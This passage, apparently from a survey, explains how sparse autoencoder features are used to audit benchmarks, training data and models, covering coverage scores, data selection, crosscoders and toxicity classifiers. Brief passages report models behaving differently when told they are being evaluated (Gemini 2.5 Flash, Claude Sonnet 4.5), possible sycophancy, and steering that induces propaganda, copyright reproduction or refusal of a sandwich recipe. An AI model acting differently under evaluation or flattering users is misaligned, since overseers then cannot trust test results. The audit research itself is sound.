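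Even well-chosen features can mislead an auditor who wants to know which skills a benchmark tests. Bohacek and colleagues compared their coverage scores with ratings from Arena-Hard-Auto, which uses a language model to rate each test item for seven qualities. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, it rated 99% of the items as needing problem-solving and none as needing creativity. But average coverage was 0.03 for the features that matched problem-solving and 0.06 for those that matched creativity. A likely reason is that many features respond to what a text mentions, and a word problem requires problem-solving without mentioning it. The coverage score is therefore better evidence about missing subjects than about missing skills.

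### Confirming a gap in the text

Bohacek and colleagues also analysed MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with a dictionary of transcoders (close relatives of sparse autoencoders) for Qwen3-4B. They looked for pairs of features that hardly ever appeared together in the questions. One pair, Cuba and military invasions, suggested that the Cuban Missile Crisis might be missing. Another, historical events and the Middle East, suggested the same of the Arab Spring. A keyword search and a manual review confirmed that MMLU had no questions on either.

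This is the best evidence that the method can find real gaps, because the confirmation doesn't depend on the features. But someone had to recognise the two events. Feature numbers in this dictionary go up to at least 159,486, which gives more than 12 billion pairs, and nearly all of those pairs, such as Cuba and knitting, are empty for uninteresting reasons.

The same dictionary showed weak coverage of compilation and computer security in SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. This gap is also real, because the bugs come from twelve code repositories, none of which is a compiler or a security project.

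Another missing feature is almost certainly a false alarm. A feature labelled "mathematical reasoning and trigonometry", from a dictionary for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, was missing from the whole suite. But the suite includes MATH, a collection of competition problems that contains trigonometry. When Bohacek and colleagues sorted the MATH questions by skill with another tool, EvalTree, one of the groups was about trigonometric principles. Either the label is too broad for what makes the feature fire, or other features respond to the trigonometry in MATH.

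Before reporting that a dataset lacks a concept, an auditor should look for other features with similar labels and then search the text. A keyword search is enough to find a named event. For something less specific, such as a careful weighing of evidence, a language model can annotate a sample of the items.

### Repetition and overlap between benchmarks

Coverage can also show what a benchmark would add to an existing suite. *Qwen-Scope* represents each benchmark as the set of features that are active on the last token of at least one question. A feature counts the same whether it fires on one question or on all of them, so the method identifies which features a benchmark reaches but doesn't measure how well it covers them.

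These sets can show how repetitive a benchmark is. The usual way to measure this is to rank a group of models on random subsets of the questions and see how large the subsets must be for the ranking to match the one from the full benchmark. The Qwen Team measure the match with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when all pairs of models are in the same order in both rankings and 0.8 when 90% of them are. They average $\tau$ over all subset sizes, and a high average means that a few questions would have been enough to rank the models. This method requires running every model on every question.

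The cheaper version uses only features. Let $F$ be the number of different features that a benchmark's $N$ questions activate, and $c_n$ the share of those features that $n$ randomly chosen questions activate on average. The feature redundancy is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{n=1}^{N} c_n.$$

If all four questions in a benchmark activate the same two features, any one question activates both, so every $c_n$ is 1 and the redundancy is 4/2 = 2. If each question instead activates two features that no other question activates, $F$ is 8 and the values of $c_n$ are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. These sum to 2.5, so the redundancy is 2.5/8, or about 0.31.

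The Qwen Team computed both measures for 17 benchmarks, using 26 pretraining checkpoints to get the rankings. The Spearman correlation between the measures was about 0.85. The number of questions doesn't fully explain this correlation. GSM8K, with 1,319 questions, was more redundant than MMLU-Redux, with 3,000, and SuperGPQA had low redundancy despite having 26,529.

With only 17 benchmarks, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 0.95 for the correlation. The checkpoints also differed in how long they had been trained, so some were probably much better than others, which would make them easy to rank with few questions. Ranking today's leading models, which are often within a point or two of each other, would take more questions than this result suggests.

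Comparing benchmarks is more useful for finding gaps. The overlap of benchmark A with benchmark B is the share of A's features that B also activates. MATH activates 63% of the features in GSM8K, while GSM8K activates only 10% of those in MATH, so MATH activates about six times as many features. Part of that difference may come from size, because extra questions can add features but never remove them, and the standard MATH test has 5,000 questions. An auditor can control for this by comparing equally large samples.

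The correlation of 0.76 between feature overlap and similar model rankings, mentioned earlier, comes from 28 pairs of benchmarks. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the pairs, is slightly lower at 0.71. The pairs come from only eight benchmarks, each of which appears in seven pairs, so the evidence is weaker than 28 independent pairs would provide.

*Qwen-Scope* concludes that a suite containing MATH can safely drop GSM8K. That may be right for ranking models, but the effect on coverage depends on the 37% of GSM8K's features that MATH doesn't activate. If those features represent topics such as shopping and school trips, the suite loses little, but if some represent a kind of reasoning, dropping GSM8K would create a gap. Feature overlap seems to me a safer guide for adding benchmarks than for dropping them. A candidate that overlaps little with every benchmark in the suite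 probably covers something new, and is worth adding if that something is in scope.

### Choosing training examples by coverage

Developers can use the same counts to fill gaps in training data by selecting examples of rare concepts from a larger pool that already contains them. In *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025) do this for the instruction data that turns a language model into an assistant. When selecting a small set, they greedily pick examples to cover as many features as possible, counting a feature only when its value exceeds 10.

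Greedy selection stops working once no remaining example adds a new feature. For this reason, an older method that used topic tags instead of features couldn't select 5,000 examples. For larger selections, Yang and colleagues therefore sample by how similar the examples' features are.

Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection*, apply the idea mainly to image classifiers and choose a new subset of the training data in every epoch (one round of training). Each image gets two feature scores:

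- The common-feature score adds up the frequent features that the image activates, each divided by the number of classes in which it occurs. A feature found in two classes counts for 0.5, and one found in 100 classes for 0.01.
- The rare-feature score adds up one divided by the number of images that activate each feature. A feature that fires on four images counts for 0.25.

Training starts with images that score high on common features and gradually moves towards rare ones. A penalty lowers the priority of images the model has already seen often, so the selection rotates. The last 15% of epochs normally use all the data.

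On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a ResNet-18 network reached 78.4% accuracy when trained on 70% of the images per epoch and 76.7% when trained on 30%, against 78.2% with all of them. On ImageNet, a ResNet-34 trained on 30% per epoch reached 73.8%, against 73.1% for full training, but it trained for more epochs to use the same total computation. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, training was 2.5 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 0.4 points.

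In an ablation on CIFAR-100, the full method reached 79.1% accuracy, and the rotation penalty alone, with no feature scores, reached 78.1%. Adding only the rare-feature score to the penalty left accuracy at 78.1%, and adding only the common-feature score lowered it to 77.2%. The two scores together therefore added about one point, and most of the method's success comes from the rotation penalty, which keeps the model from seeing the same images repeatedly.

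In the rare-feature score, a feature that fires on only one image in the dataset adds a full point, as much as 1,000 features that each fire on 1,000 images add together. This is a weakness for audits too, because that image may be a corrupted file rather than the only example of something important.

### Writing examples for missing features

If the pool has no examples of a concept, someone has to create them. In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this by first passing a large collection of task-relevant text, called the anchor dataset, through a language model and recording every feature whose maximum value in at least one text exceeds a threshold. GPT-4o mini then reads the passages on which each feature fires most strongly and decides whether the feature matters for the task. For toxicity detection, it kept a feature for questions about robbery and dropped one that fires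 on the word "According".

They call the share of these relevant features that a training set also activates its feature activation coverage. If the anchor activates ten relevant features and the training set activates six of them, the coverage is 0.6 and four features are missing. For each missing feature, a language model then writes new examples in two steps:

1. It writes a few candidates from the feature's label. Li and colleagues run them through the sparse autoencoder and keep one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly.
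2. It sees both as a demonstration of what to aim for and writes more examples. Only those that activate the feature above the threshold go into the training set.

The second step produced higher coverage than writing directly from the label. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the resulting data and compared it with the same model trained on data from seven other synthesis methods.

| Task and measure | Baseline | Best other synthesis method | Missing-feature data |
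|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection (AUPRC, in %) | 39.0 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| Reward modelling (accuracy, in %) | 62.9 | 72.8 | 76.2 |
| Instruction following (win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length, in %) | 1.8 | 11.3 | 20.3 |

AUPRC measures how well a classifier finds toxic texts without false alarms. A reward model predicts which of two answers people prefer. The method also performed best on a fourth task, steering a model's behaviour, where the results of several rival methods varied widely. For instruction following, 2,000 generated examples gave about the same win rate as 300,000 examples from Magpie, an earlier method.

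Across training sets for toxicity detection, feature coverage and AUPRC had a correlation of 0.95. Better data could raise both, so the correlation alone doesn't show that higher coverage raised AUPRC. A more direct experiment kept the training set at 200 examples and varied the share of missing features they covered from 30% to 100%. AUPRC rose at every step. Writing more examples for the same features helped much less. Measures of variety in words, grammar or embeddings were only weakly related to performance, which makes it less likely that the gains came from more varied text in general.

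Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 left the number of missing features almost unchanged but improved AUPRC, probably because weak firings are often noise. At 4, few features remained to write examples for, and performance fell.

The generated data also helped other models. Li and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to find missing features, then trained Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B on the resulting examples. AUPRC rose from 27.7 to 47.2 for Mistral and from 51.4 to 68.2 for Qwen2. Qwen2 scored 1.6 to 5.1 points higher with targets from Llama's features than with targets from its own, depending on which model wrote the examples. These results support using one reader model to find gaps in data meant for another.

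In that experiment, though, Llama itself reached only 49.1, about the same as with the full human-annotated dataset and well below the 62.6 in the main comparison. The size of the gain evidently depends a lot on the set-up, which a developer should expect to tune.

Li and colleagues warn that features from a single layer may not be enough for complex reasoning, citing preliminary results on maths and coding tests. The anchor dataset is another limit, because a relevant concept that never appears in it can't be listed as missing, so the generated data will include that concept only by accident. A later section covers how *Qwen-Scope* similarly uses missing features to write safety training data.

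## Finding what a model overproduces, avoids or does badly

Improving the training data is meant to improve the model, so an auditor also has to examine the model itself. The model may do badly on a concept, which is a model gap, or it may handle the concept well but bring it up too often or avoid it. Auditors can use sparse features to look for these problems in three ways.

- **Comparing outputs.** The auditor passes a model's answers or images through a reader model and counts features, as with any other dataset. This shows what the model produces more or less often than another model, or than real data. It doesn't show whether the output is correct.
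- **Weighting test scores by features.** The auditor takes a benchmark the model has already answered and checks which features are active on the questions it got wrong. This points to subjects that go with poor performance, but not to the reason for it.
- **Comparing internals.** The auditor trains one dictionary on the activations of two models and looks for features that only one of them uses. This can reveal differences that haven't appeared in any output, but it requires access to both models' activations.

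### Answers to the same prompts

The frequency difference found roughly the right concepts in tests where the researchers knew how the datasets differed. With real chatbots nobody knows the right answer in advance, and a ranked list of 200 features is long and repetitive. Jiang and colleagues therefore wrote new labels for the top features and had a language model condense them into at most ten hypotheses, each describing a property of an answer. A judge model then read every answer and decided whether it had the property. The percentages they report come from the judge and not from the features, which makes them more trustworthy than raw firing frequencies. (A later section covers how reliable such judges are.)

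On 1,000 chat prompts, Grok-4 cleared up ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than nine other frontier models and invited further interaction 46 points more often. One prompt was a riddle about eggs in a carton that ended with a question about how many had left "the basket". Grok-4 pointed out that there was no basket earlier in the riddle, worked through several readings, and asked for more context if none of them fitted.

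The same method can find side effects of training that few people would think to test for. LLaVA-NeXT is a model for images and text, and its language component was fine-tuned from the chatbot Vicuna-7B. Its answers contained stray words such as "nobody" and "everybody" 8.6 points more often than Vicuna's. In one case it refused a sexual request in standard wording, then added a taunt about the request that began with "nobody".

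A third comparison changed only the instructions. Jiang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,000 programming problems, with and without a system prompt telling it it was being evaluated. With the prompt, its answers showed structured thinking 19 percentage points more often and formal definitions in an academic tone 18 percentage points more often. This could mean the model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested, but any extra system prompt might make its answers more formal. Comparing the evaluation prompt with a deployment prompt of the same length would help separate the two explanations.

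The alternative was to have a language model read the answers in pairs, list the differences, and then summarise or cluster them. This used two to eight times as many tokens. The feature method saves the most when there are many models, because it computes the features of each answer only once, while the language model has to reread the answers for every new comparison. The hypotheses from features also had larger judged differences on average, and more of them passed the judge's check when several models were compared. The average difference somewhat favours the feature method, since it selects features for large frequency differences, while a language model lists any differences it finds. Features identified specific habits, such as asking a clarifying question, while the language model identified broader qualities, such as flawed reasoning. An auditor who mainly cares about reasoning errors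 would probably want both methods.

### Trends over successive models

Jiang and colleagues also compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, looking for features that became more frequent with each one. Each new model gave more nuanced explanations that included trade-offs or critiques. Personalised offers of further help, such as to explore a particular detail, began with GPT-4.1. The answers alone don't show whether OpenAI intended these changes.

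Some habits show up only on certain prompts, so the researchers also looked for pairs of features, one in the prompt and one in the answer, that became more strongly associated over time. One pair linked role-play requests with treating objects as people. To test this, they wrote 185 new role-play prompts. The newer models personified objects more, and GPT-5 did so almost every time. An auditor who looked only at overall frequencies could easily have missed this, because role-play is a small part of ordinary chat.

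Sparse features can also help auditors find broken outputs rather than text that describes them. When Jiang and colleagues searched for text in which a model was stuck in a repetitive loop, ordinary text embeddings returned a document that discussed such loops, while the sparse features returned one that repeated the same French phrase about fear.

Comparing models with each other can't reveal a habit they all share, because if every chatbot avoids a subject, none stands out. Finding a shared habit requires a reference dataset that no model produced.

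### Concepts that image models leave out

For image generators, photographs can serve as the reference. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, took 10,000 images with captions from LAION-5B, a huge collection of pictures from the web. They gave each caption to four image models and compared the generated pictures with the originals. (Bohacek also led the benchmark study in the previous section.)

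The reader model was DINOv2, a vision model that learned from images without labels. Its dictionary has 32,000 features and is archetypal, meaning each feature's direction is a weighted average of real data points. This keeps the directions close to the data and makes the dictionary less dependent on the random starting point of training.

The score for feature $k$ compares its mean strength in the two sets of images:

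$$\delta(k) = \sigma\!\left(\bar{s}_k(\text{generated}) - \bar{s}_k(\text{real})\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A feature with the same mean strength in the real and generated images scores 0.5. A feature with a mean strength of 1 in the real images and 3.5 in the generated ones scores about 0.92, and the reverse gives about 0.08. The paper calls a concept suppressed if its score is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9. Both cut-offs correspond to a difference in mean strength of about 2.2.

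The second line of the definition looks equivalent to the first but has the opposite sign. It divides the probability of the concept in the generated images by the sum of its probabilities in both sets, and defines probability as proportional to $\exp(-\sum s_k)$, where the sum runs over the images. With one image in each set, and a strength of 3.5 in the generated image and 1 in the other, the first line gives 0.92 and the second gives 0.08. The mistake probably comes from the physics notation, where a high energy means that something is unlikely, whereas a high feature value means that the concept is present. The paper's examples and its explanation of the cut-offs match the first line, so a low score means that the model leaves the concept out. Code based on the second line would label suppressed concepts as exaggerated and exaggerated ones as suppressed.

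The two lines also differ in scale, because the first uses averages and the second uses sums. Suppose a feature has a value of 10 in 1% of the real images and never fires in the generated ones. Its mean strength falls from 0.1 to 0, and the first line gives a score of 0.475, far from the cut-off. A sum over 10,000 images would push the score to one of its extremes. Bird feeders are surely rare in web images, yet they appear among the suppressed concepts, so the published scores probably involve some scaling that the formula leaves out. An auditor should report firing frequencies alongside the scores.

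In all four models, the distribution of scores had a longer tail on the suppressed side. Besides bird feeders, the suppressed concepts included DVD discs and the white space on documents, which every model failed to reproduce even when the caption asked for it. Kandinsky left out pans, which the other three models drew correctly. The exaggerated concepts included wood textures in the background, palm trees, and dark, nearly solid shadows under animals. The researchers found no clear case of a concept that only one model exaggerated.

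Related models had similar blindspots. Scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 had a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.41 between 1.5 and PixArt and 0.46 between 1.5 and Kandinsky. Concepts that were rare in the real images tended to have larger discrepancies. This could mean that models learn rare concepts badly, but estimates for rare features are also noisier, so some large discrepancies would occur by chance.

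The score also mixes real omissions with cases where the caption never mentioned the concept. If a photograph shows a bird feeder but its caption mentions only the garden, a generated picture without a feeder isn't a failure. Using only images whose captions name the concept would exclude such cases.

The same features can flag possible memorisation. For each pair of images, the researchers measured how much the generated picture differed from the original across all features. Some pairs with almost no difference were near copies of frequent templates, such as a standard outline of a piece of clothing. Inspecting the pictures by eye is enough to suspect memorisation, but the paper doesn't estimate how common it is. A small difference can also mean that the model followed a detailed caption well, so an auditor would have to look for the suspected template in the training data.

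Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 date from 2022, and the other two models are from about the same time. Image generators have changed a lot since then, so an auditor would need to rerun the comparison before claiming that a current one leaves white space out of documents. Rerunning it is fairly easy because the method doesn't need access to the generator's internals.

### Test scores for each feature

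Counting features in outputs doesn't measure whether the outputs are correct. Benchmarks do, but an overall score can hide large differences between topics. One model scored 54% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but its scores on individual topics ranged from 27% to 74%, according to an analysis cited in Bohacek and colleagues' benchmark study. Their study uses coverage scores to describe what a benchmark contains, and a second score to describe how well a model does where each feature is active.

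Let $m_i$ be the model's score on item $i$, from 0 to 1, and $s_{c,i}$ the activation of feature $c$ on that item, averaged per token. The model score for the feature is

$$\chi^{\text{model}}_c = \frac{\sum_i m_i\, s_{c,i}}{\sum_i s_{c,i}}$$

Suppose a benchmark has three items, the model scores 1, 0 and 1 on them, and a feature's activations are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The feature's weighted score is (0.2 + 0.2)/1.0 = 0.4, while plain accuracy is 0.67. The weighted score is lower because the feature is most active on the item the model gets wrong. Bohacek and colleagues then average each feature's scores over all benchmarks in which it is active.

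For Llama 3.1 8B on ten benchmarks, the best-scoring features concerned programming, data handling and the assistant's commitment to help. The worst included these:

- **Refusals and boundaries**, such as "The assistant needs to politely reject or redirect inappropriate requests".
- **Time**, including the formatting of historical dates and cooking times in recipes.
- **Letters and arithmetic**, including code that checks for palindromes and the addition sign in calculations.
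- **Appeals to intuition**, which the researchers present as a weakness that nobody had studied before.

The researchers interpret the high scores for helpfulness and low scores for refusals as a sign of sycophancy (flattering or giving in to the user). The scores are weak evidence for this because, as the previous section described, hardly any items in these benchmarks ask the model to refuse anything. A low score on the refusal feature means that the model often answered wrongly on items where the feature was active, perhaps faintly. An auditor can test whether the model refuses well by sending it requests that it ought to refuse.

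Features active on very few items can also easily get extreme scores by luck. If the model gets 70% of the items right, a feature equally active on two of them has a 9% chance of scoring zero. A thousand such features would produce about 90 apparent model gaps. An auditor can compute an effective number of items, $(\sum_i s_{c,i})^2 / \sum_i s_{c,i}^2$, and ignore features for which it is small. This number is about 2.3 in the three-item example, which is too few to draw any conclusion.

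The robustness checks in the paper don't settle this. Bohacek and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times, leaving out a random 20% of the items each time, and the model scores had a standard deviation of only 0.014. But a feature that fires on a single wrongly answered item scores zero whenever that item is in the sample, so its score looks stable. They also removed the 100 items most closely associated with the worst features, and the median score rose by 1.3% on average. Removing wrong answers would raise the score by roughly that much whether or not the features meant anything.

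### Hard questions

A feature can also get a low score just because it tends to appear in difficult questions. Bohacek and colleagues call this the hard-question confound and leave a correction to future work.

Suppose half the items in a benchmark are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right, for an overall accuracy of 65%. If a feature for dates has 80% of its activation on hard items, its expected score is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50. That is 15 points below the overall accuracy, even if dates make no difference to whether the model answers correctly.

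When Bohacek and colleagues analysed Llama's results with features from Gemma 2 2B, they found similar themes among the best and worst features, including time. The themes therefore don't depend on one dictionary. But both analyses used the same questions and the same right and wrong answers, so a second dictionary doesn't correct for hard questions, which would lower both sets of scores.

Other models' results on the same questions would be more useful. If several comparable models also average 0.50 on the date feature, the questions are probably hard. If they average 0.70, the gap is likely specific to the model under audit. A weakness that all the models share would still look like difficulty, so an auditor who suspects one needs matched questions that differ only in the concept, such as the same calculation with and without dates.

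### Words that one model predicts better

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) builds a comparison of two models into its features, based on how well each model predicts the next word of existing text. A word that is equally hard for both produces no difference, so the difficulty of the text distorts the comparison much less.

For each word, BehaviorBox joins 768 numbers from a separate text model, which describe the word in its context, with the two probabilities the compared models gave it. An autoencoder with 3,000 features then learns patterns in these lists of 770 numbers. Two numbers would have little influence among 770, so Tjuatja and Neubig scaled the probabilities up to 70% of the total magnitude. They kept only features with a clear difference in probability between the models, and labelled them with a language model, correcting some labels by hand.

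They compared versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2, two families of open models, on about 80 million words. Larger models were better at archaic spelling and dialect. The chat version of Llama 2 7B predicted the text much worse overall than the version without chat training, but did better on 17 of the 26 features that distinguished the two. Llama and OLMo models of the same size performed almost equally overall, yet comparing them produced the most distinguishing features of all, so average performance is evidently a poor guide to how much two models differ.

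A model that predicts a word well may not write it often, so Tjuatja and Neubig also tested whether the features predicted differences in the models' own writing. They picked eight strings, such as tabs, commas and "https", and predicted which 13B model would produce each one more often. In 500 free generations from each model, six of the eight predictions held at the 5% level. With a Bonferroni correction for eight tests, three would remain. One of the failures was "morrow", as in the old spelling "to-morrow", which didn't appear in the sample. In a larger sample of 5,000 generations, Llama wrote it 20 times and OLMo never did.

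### One dictionary for two models

Both methods so far depend on text or images that the auditor has collected. Comparing activations can reveal computations that don't appear in a model's output. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used such comparisons to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5 came to recognise evaluations during training. Other researchers have used them to study emergent misalignment, which the next section covers.

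A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for both models, so nobody has to match features between two. It takes the activations $\mathbf{x}^A$ and $\mathbf{x}^B$ of the two models on the same piece of text, and has an encoder and a decoder for each model. Leaving out the offsets, it computes one set of feature values:

$$\mathbf{a} = \mathrm{BatchTopK}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\left(W^A_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x}^A + W^B_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x}^B\right)\right)$$

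Each decoder then rebuilds its own model's activations from the same values $\mathbf{a}$. A feature therefore has two directions, $\mathbf{d}^A$ and $\mathbf{d}^B$, and their lengths show how much each model uses it:

$$R^A = \frac{\lVert\mathbf{d}^A\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{d}^A\rVert + \lVert\mathbf{d}^B\rVert}$$

Lengths of 2 and 2 give 0.5, meaning the models share the feature. Lengths of 2 and 0 give 1, meaning only model A has it.

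Training tends to favour shared features over exclusive ones. For example, it favours a feature that lowers the reconstruction error by 3 in each model, for a total of 6, over one that lowers it by 5 in model A only, although the auditor wants the second feature. In a crosscoder for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B, even the 500 features most biased towards Llama had an average $R$ of 0.89, so none of them was likely to be strictly exclusive.

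Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserve part of the dictionary for each model. Features in Llama's part can only help rebuild Llama's activations, and features in Qwen's part can only help rebuild Qwen's. They tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two simulated models. The new design found more of these exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts, but it usually also produced more false positives. This is partly because every feature in a reserved part counts as exclusive, however similar the two models are. The auditor chooses the size of the reserved parts, and this determines how many features are listed as exclusive.

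### Political features and copyright refusals

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared two pairs of models, using 100 million pairs of activations from web text and chats for each crosscoder. They read the labels of the exclusive features for anything potentially worrying, then steered the models with the candidates by adding a feature's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model wrote.

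Qwen3-8B had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature produced propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. Qwen also had narrower features for official positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's lending to other countries. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had a feature for American exceptionalism. Strengthening it turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority, but weakening it had no interpretable effect.

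The evidence for a slant in everyday use is stronger for Qwen than for Llama. Qwen refused without any intervention, while Llama's default answer was balanced and became nationalistic only when the researchers intervened. An auditor would have to compare outputs to find out whether Llama favours the United States in ordinary answers.

The second pair was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek trained further. GPT-OSS had a feature that controls copyright refusals. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, and weakening it made the model try to reproduce protected text, though it mostly made the text up. The DeepSeek model also had a Communist Party feature, which the paper counts as a replication, but the feature may have come from Qwen.

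Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political features, but the copyright feature surprised them, so it is the better example of discovery.

### Checking that a feature is exclusive

Jiralerspong and Bricken's checks on the main features included an exclusivity score that doesn't rely on the crosscoder. They trained a linear function to map one model's activations to the other's, used it to map a feature's direction into the other model, and steered both models along that feature. Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. All the political features and the copyright feature scored 5, the maximum.

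The researchers caution that an exclusive feature is a difference in representation and doesn't mean that the other model lacks the concept. For example, a Llama feature for floating islands also got a score of 5, because the translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user" instead of writing about islands. Qwen surely knows something about islands, so the score shows that the linear map couldn't carry the feature across.

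Steering on 30 prompts gave better evidence that the political features affect behaviour. Strengthening the American exceptionalism feature raised Llama's rating for such claims step by step while its answers stayed coherent, but Qwen's rating stayed at the bottom of the scale. The Communist Party feature had a strong effect in Qwen and almost none in Llama. Strengthening either feature led to mentions of that feature's own country on prompts about other countries, so neither was a general feature for propaganda or national pride.

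Three crosscoders that differed only in their random starting point all found the Communist Party feature, but only two found the American exceptionalism feature, and each narrower Chinese feature also appeared in only two. Failing to find a feature in one run is therefore weak evidence that the models don't differ in that respect.

Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the features in the reserved parts don't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. They propose the method as a first screening step, followed by steering and other tests. A company could use it to compare a new model with the previous one, although in early experiments it had trouble when one model was a fine-tuned version of the other.

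### Partisan features that stop firing

Researchers can compare a model before and after training with an ordinary autoencoder instead of a crosscoder. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) used one to study how political content differs between the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had learned only to continue text, and the version Meta had then trained to follow instructions and match human preferences. Tam trained the autoencoder's 32,768 features on activations from 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress and picked out five features for partisan positions, such as attacks on Joe Biden and progressive advocacy on abortion and guns.

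Tam gave both models 84 sentence openings, most of them on political, historical or scientific subjects. The five features occasionally fired in the base model and never in the trained one. The models' writing differed in the same way. The base model continued an opening about Medicare for All by calling the policy a disaster, while the trained model described it neutrally. The two models gave similar advice on how to cook a steak.

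Tam argues that training only disconnected the model's partisan content from its output, although a feature count on the trained model would suggest that the content is gone. Adding a partisan feature's direction made the base model write partisan text but left the trained model's answers balanced. In earlier work, however, pushing the trained model along a broader partisan direction reversed its positions, so the connection seems to be weakened rather than cut. Each feature also moved the partisan score much less than the broader direction did, so a stronger push might have had an effect. Tam recorded features at only one token position per prompt, so partisan features that were silent there might still fire while the trained model writes its answer.

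The same experiment shows how an auditor could report a slant that isn't there. The trained model's answers were balanced, but its average score was slightly Republican. About two thirds of that score was a constant that came from the tweets used to train the dictionary. Most of the rest came from a single feature that responds to numbered points and formal citations. The trained model writes in that format whatever the subject, and in the tweets that activated the feature most strongly, Republicans outnumbered Democrats 18 to 2.

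## Finding safety-relevant content in data and models

Tam picked five partisan features from a dictionary built for politics. An auditor checking a dataset for weapons instructions, abuse or jailbreak prompts usually starts from a general dictionary and has to decide which features concern safety before counting them.

### Choosing features by label or by contrast

Selecting features by label means having a language model read the feature labels and mark the ones that sound relevant to safety. Selecting by contrast means running harmful and harmless examples through the reader model and keeping the features that fire more on the harmful ones.

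Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, did both with the same dictionary, which has 131,072 features and comes from the open suite for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash read 129,130 labels and marked 11,470 of them, about 9%. For the contrast, the researchers compared TRIDENT-Edge, about 19,000 harmful requests that include many jailbreaks, with Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. If feature $j$ fires on a share $p_j^{\text{harm}}$ of the harmful requests and $p_j^{\text{gen}}$ of the ordinary ones, its score is

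$$\log\frac{p_j^{\text{harm}}}{1-p_j^{\text{harm}}} - \log\frac{p_j^{\text{gen}}}{1-p_j^{\text{gen}}},$$

with a small constant added so that the score stays finite when a feature never fires. The logarithms favour rare features. A feature that rises from 0.1% of ordinary prompts to 2% of harmful ones scores about 3.0, while one that rises from 50% to 52% scores 0.08.

The researchers counted every feature with a positive score as safety-related, which gave 54,390 features, or 41% of the dictionary and 70% of the features that TRIDENT-Edge activates. Few of them can be about safety. Even among the 50 highest-scoring features, which the researchers checked by hand, 10 were generic, including features for anime communities and academic job roles. The academic feature scored high because harmful requests are often framed as academic role-play, which Alpaca lacks. Contrasting two collections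 picks up every difference between them, including differences in style.

The top 50 also includes features for women's health and sexual orientation, which the researchers counted as safety-related. An auditor who flagged every document with these features would flag a lot of harmless text about women and gay people. Comparing the harmful examples with harmless ones on the same sensitive subjects would remove many such features from the list.

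A contrast misses any danger that the harmful examples leave out. If they contain nothing about counterfeit medicines, a feature for counterfeit medicines can't get a positive score. Selecting by label doesn't have this limit, but it misses features whose labels are vague, wrong or removed by the dictionary's maker. It also misses features that matter only because of how people use them. For example, a feature labeled "Roles and positions within academia and research" could help find jailbreaks, though its label doesn't sound dangerous.

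Of the label-selected features that fire on TRIDENT-Edge, 86% also had a positive contrast score. About 7,500 features are therefore on both lists, and about 47,000 more have a positive contrast score but were not selected by label. For an audit, it makes sense to rank features by contrast and then read the labels of the top few hundred.

### A toxicity classifier without training

*Qwen-Scope* tests selection by contrast directly by using the selected features as a classifier. For each of 13 languages, the Qwen Team took 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts, ranked the features in each layer by how much their firing frequency differed between the two sets, and kept between one and ten. A new text counts as toxic if any kept feature fires on any of its tokens. Nobody has to train a classifier or read feature labels, and a reviewer can trace each flag to the feature and token that caused it.

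On 1,000 held-out English texts, the best F1 was above 0.90 for both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. The best layers were in the middle of the model or somewhat later. Using more than a few features helped little, probably because each extra feature adds false alarms. If ten features each fired independently on 2% of clean texts, together they would flag about 18% of them.

The F1 is optimistic because it comes from the layer that did best on the test texts. The inflation is probably small, because the layer with the most selective feature in the selection data was usually the best or close to it. A bigger problem is that the team reports no comparison with a trained classifier or a list of abusive words, so the result doesn't show that the features are better than either.

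The figure also comes from a test set that was half toxic. Suppose precision and recall were both 0.9 on that set, so the rule catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In a collection of 100,000 documents, 1% of them toxic, it would flag 900 toxic documents and 9,900 clean ones. Only one in twelve flagged documents would be toxic, and the rule would flag 10.8% of the collection when only 1% is toxic.

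Features found in English separated toxic from clean text well in several European languages, including Russian and French. They did worse on Arabic and Chinese, and worst on Amharic. The larger model's features transferred better. Combining the best feature from each of several layers helped most in languages where no single layer worked well.

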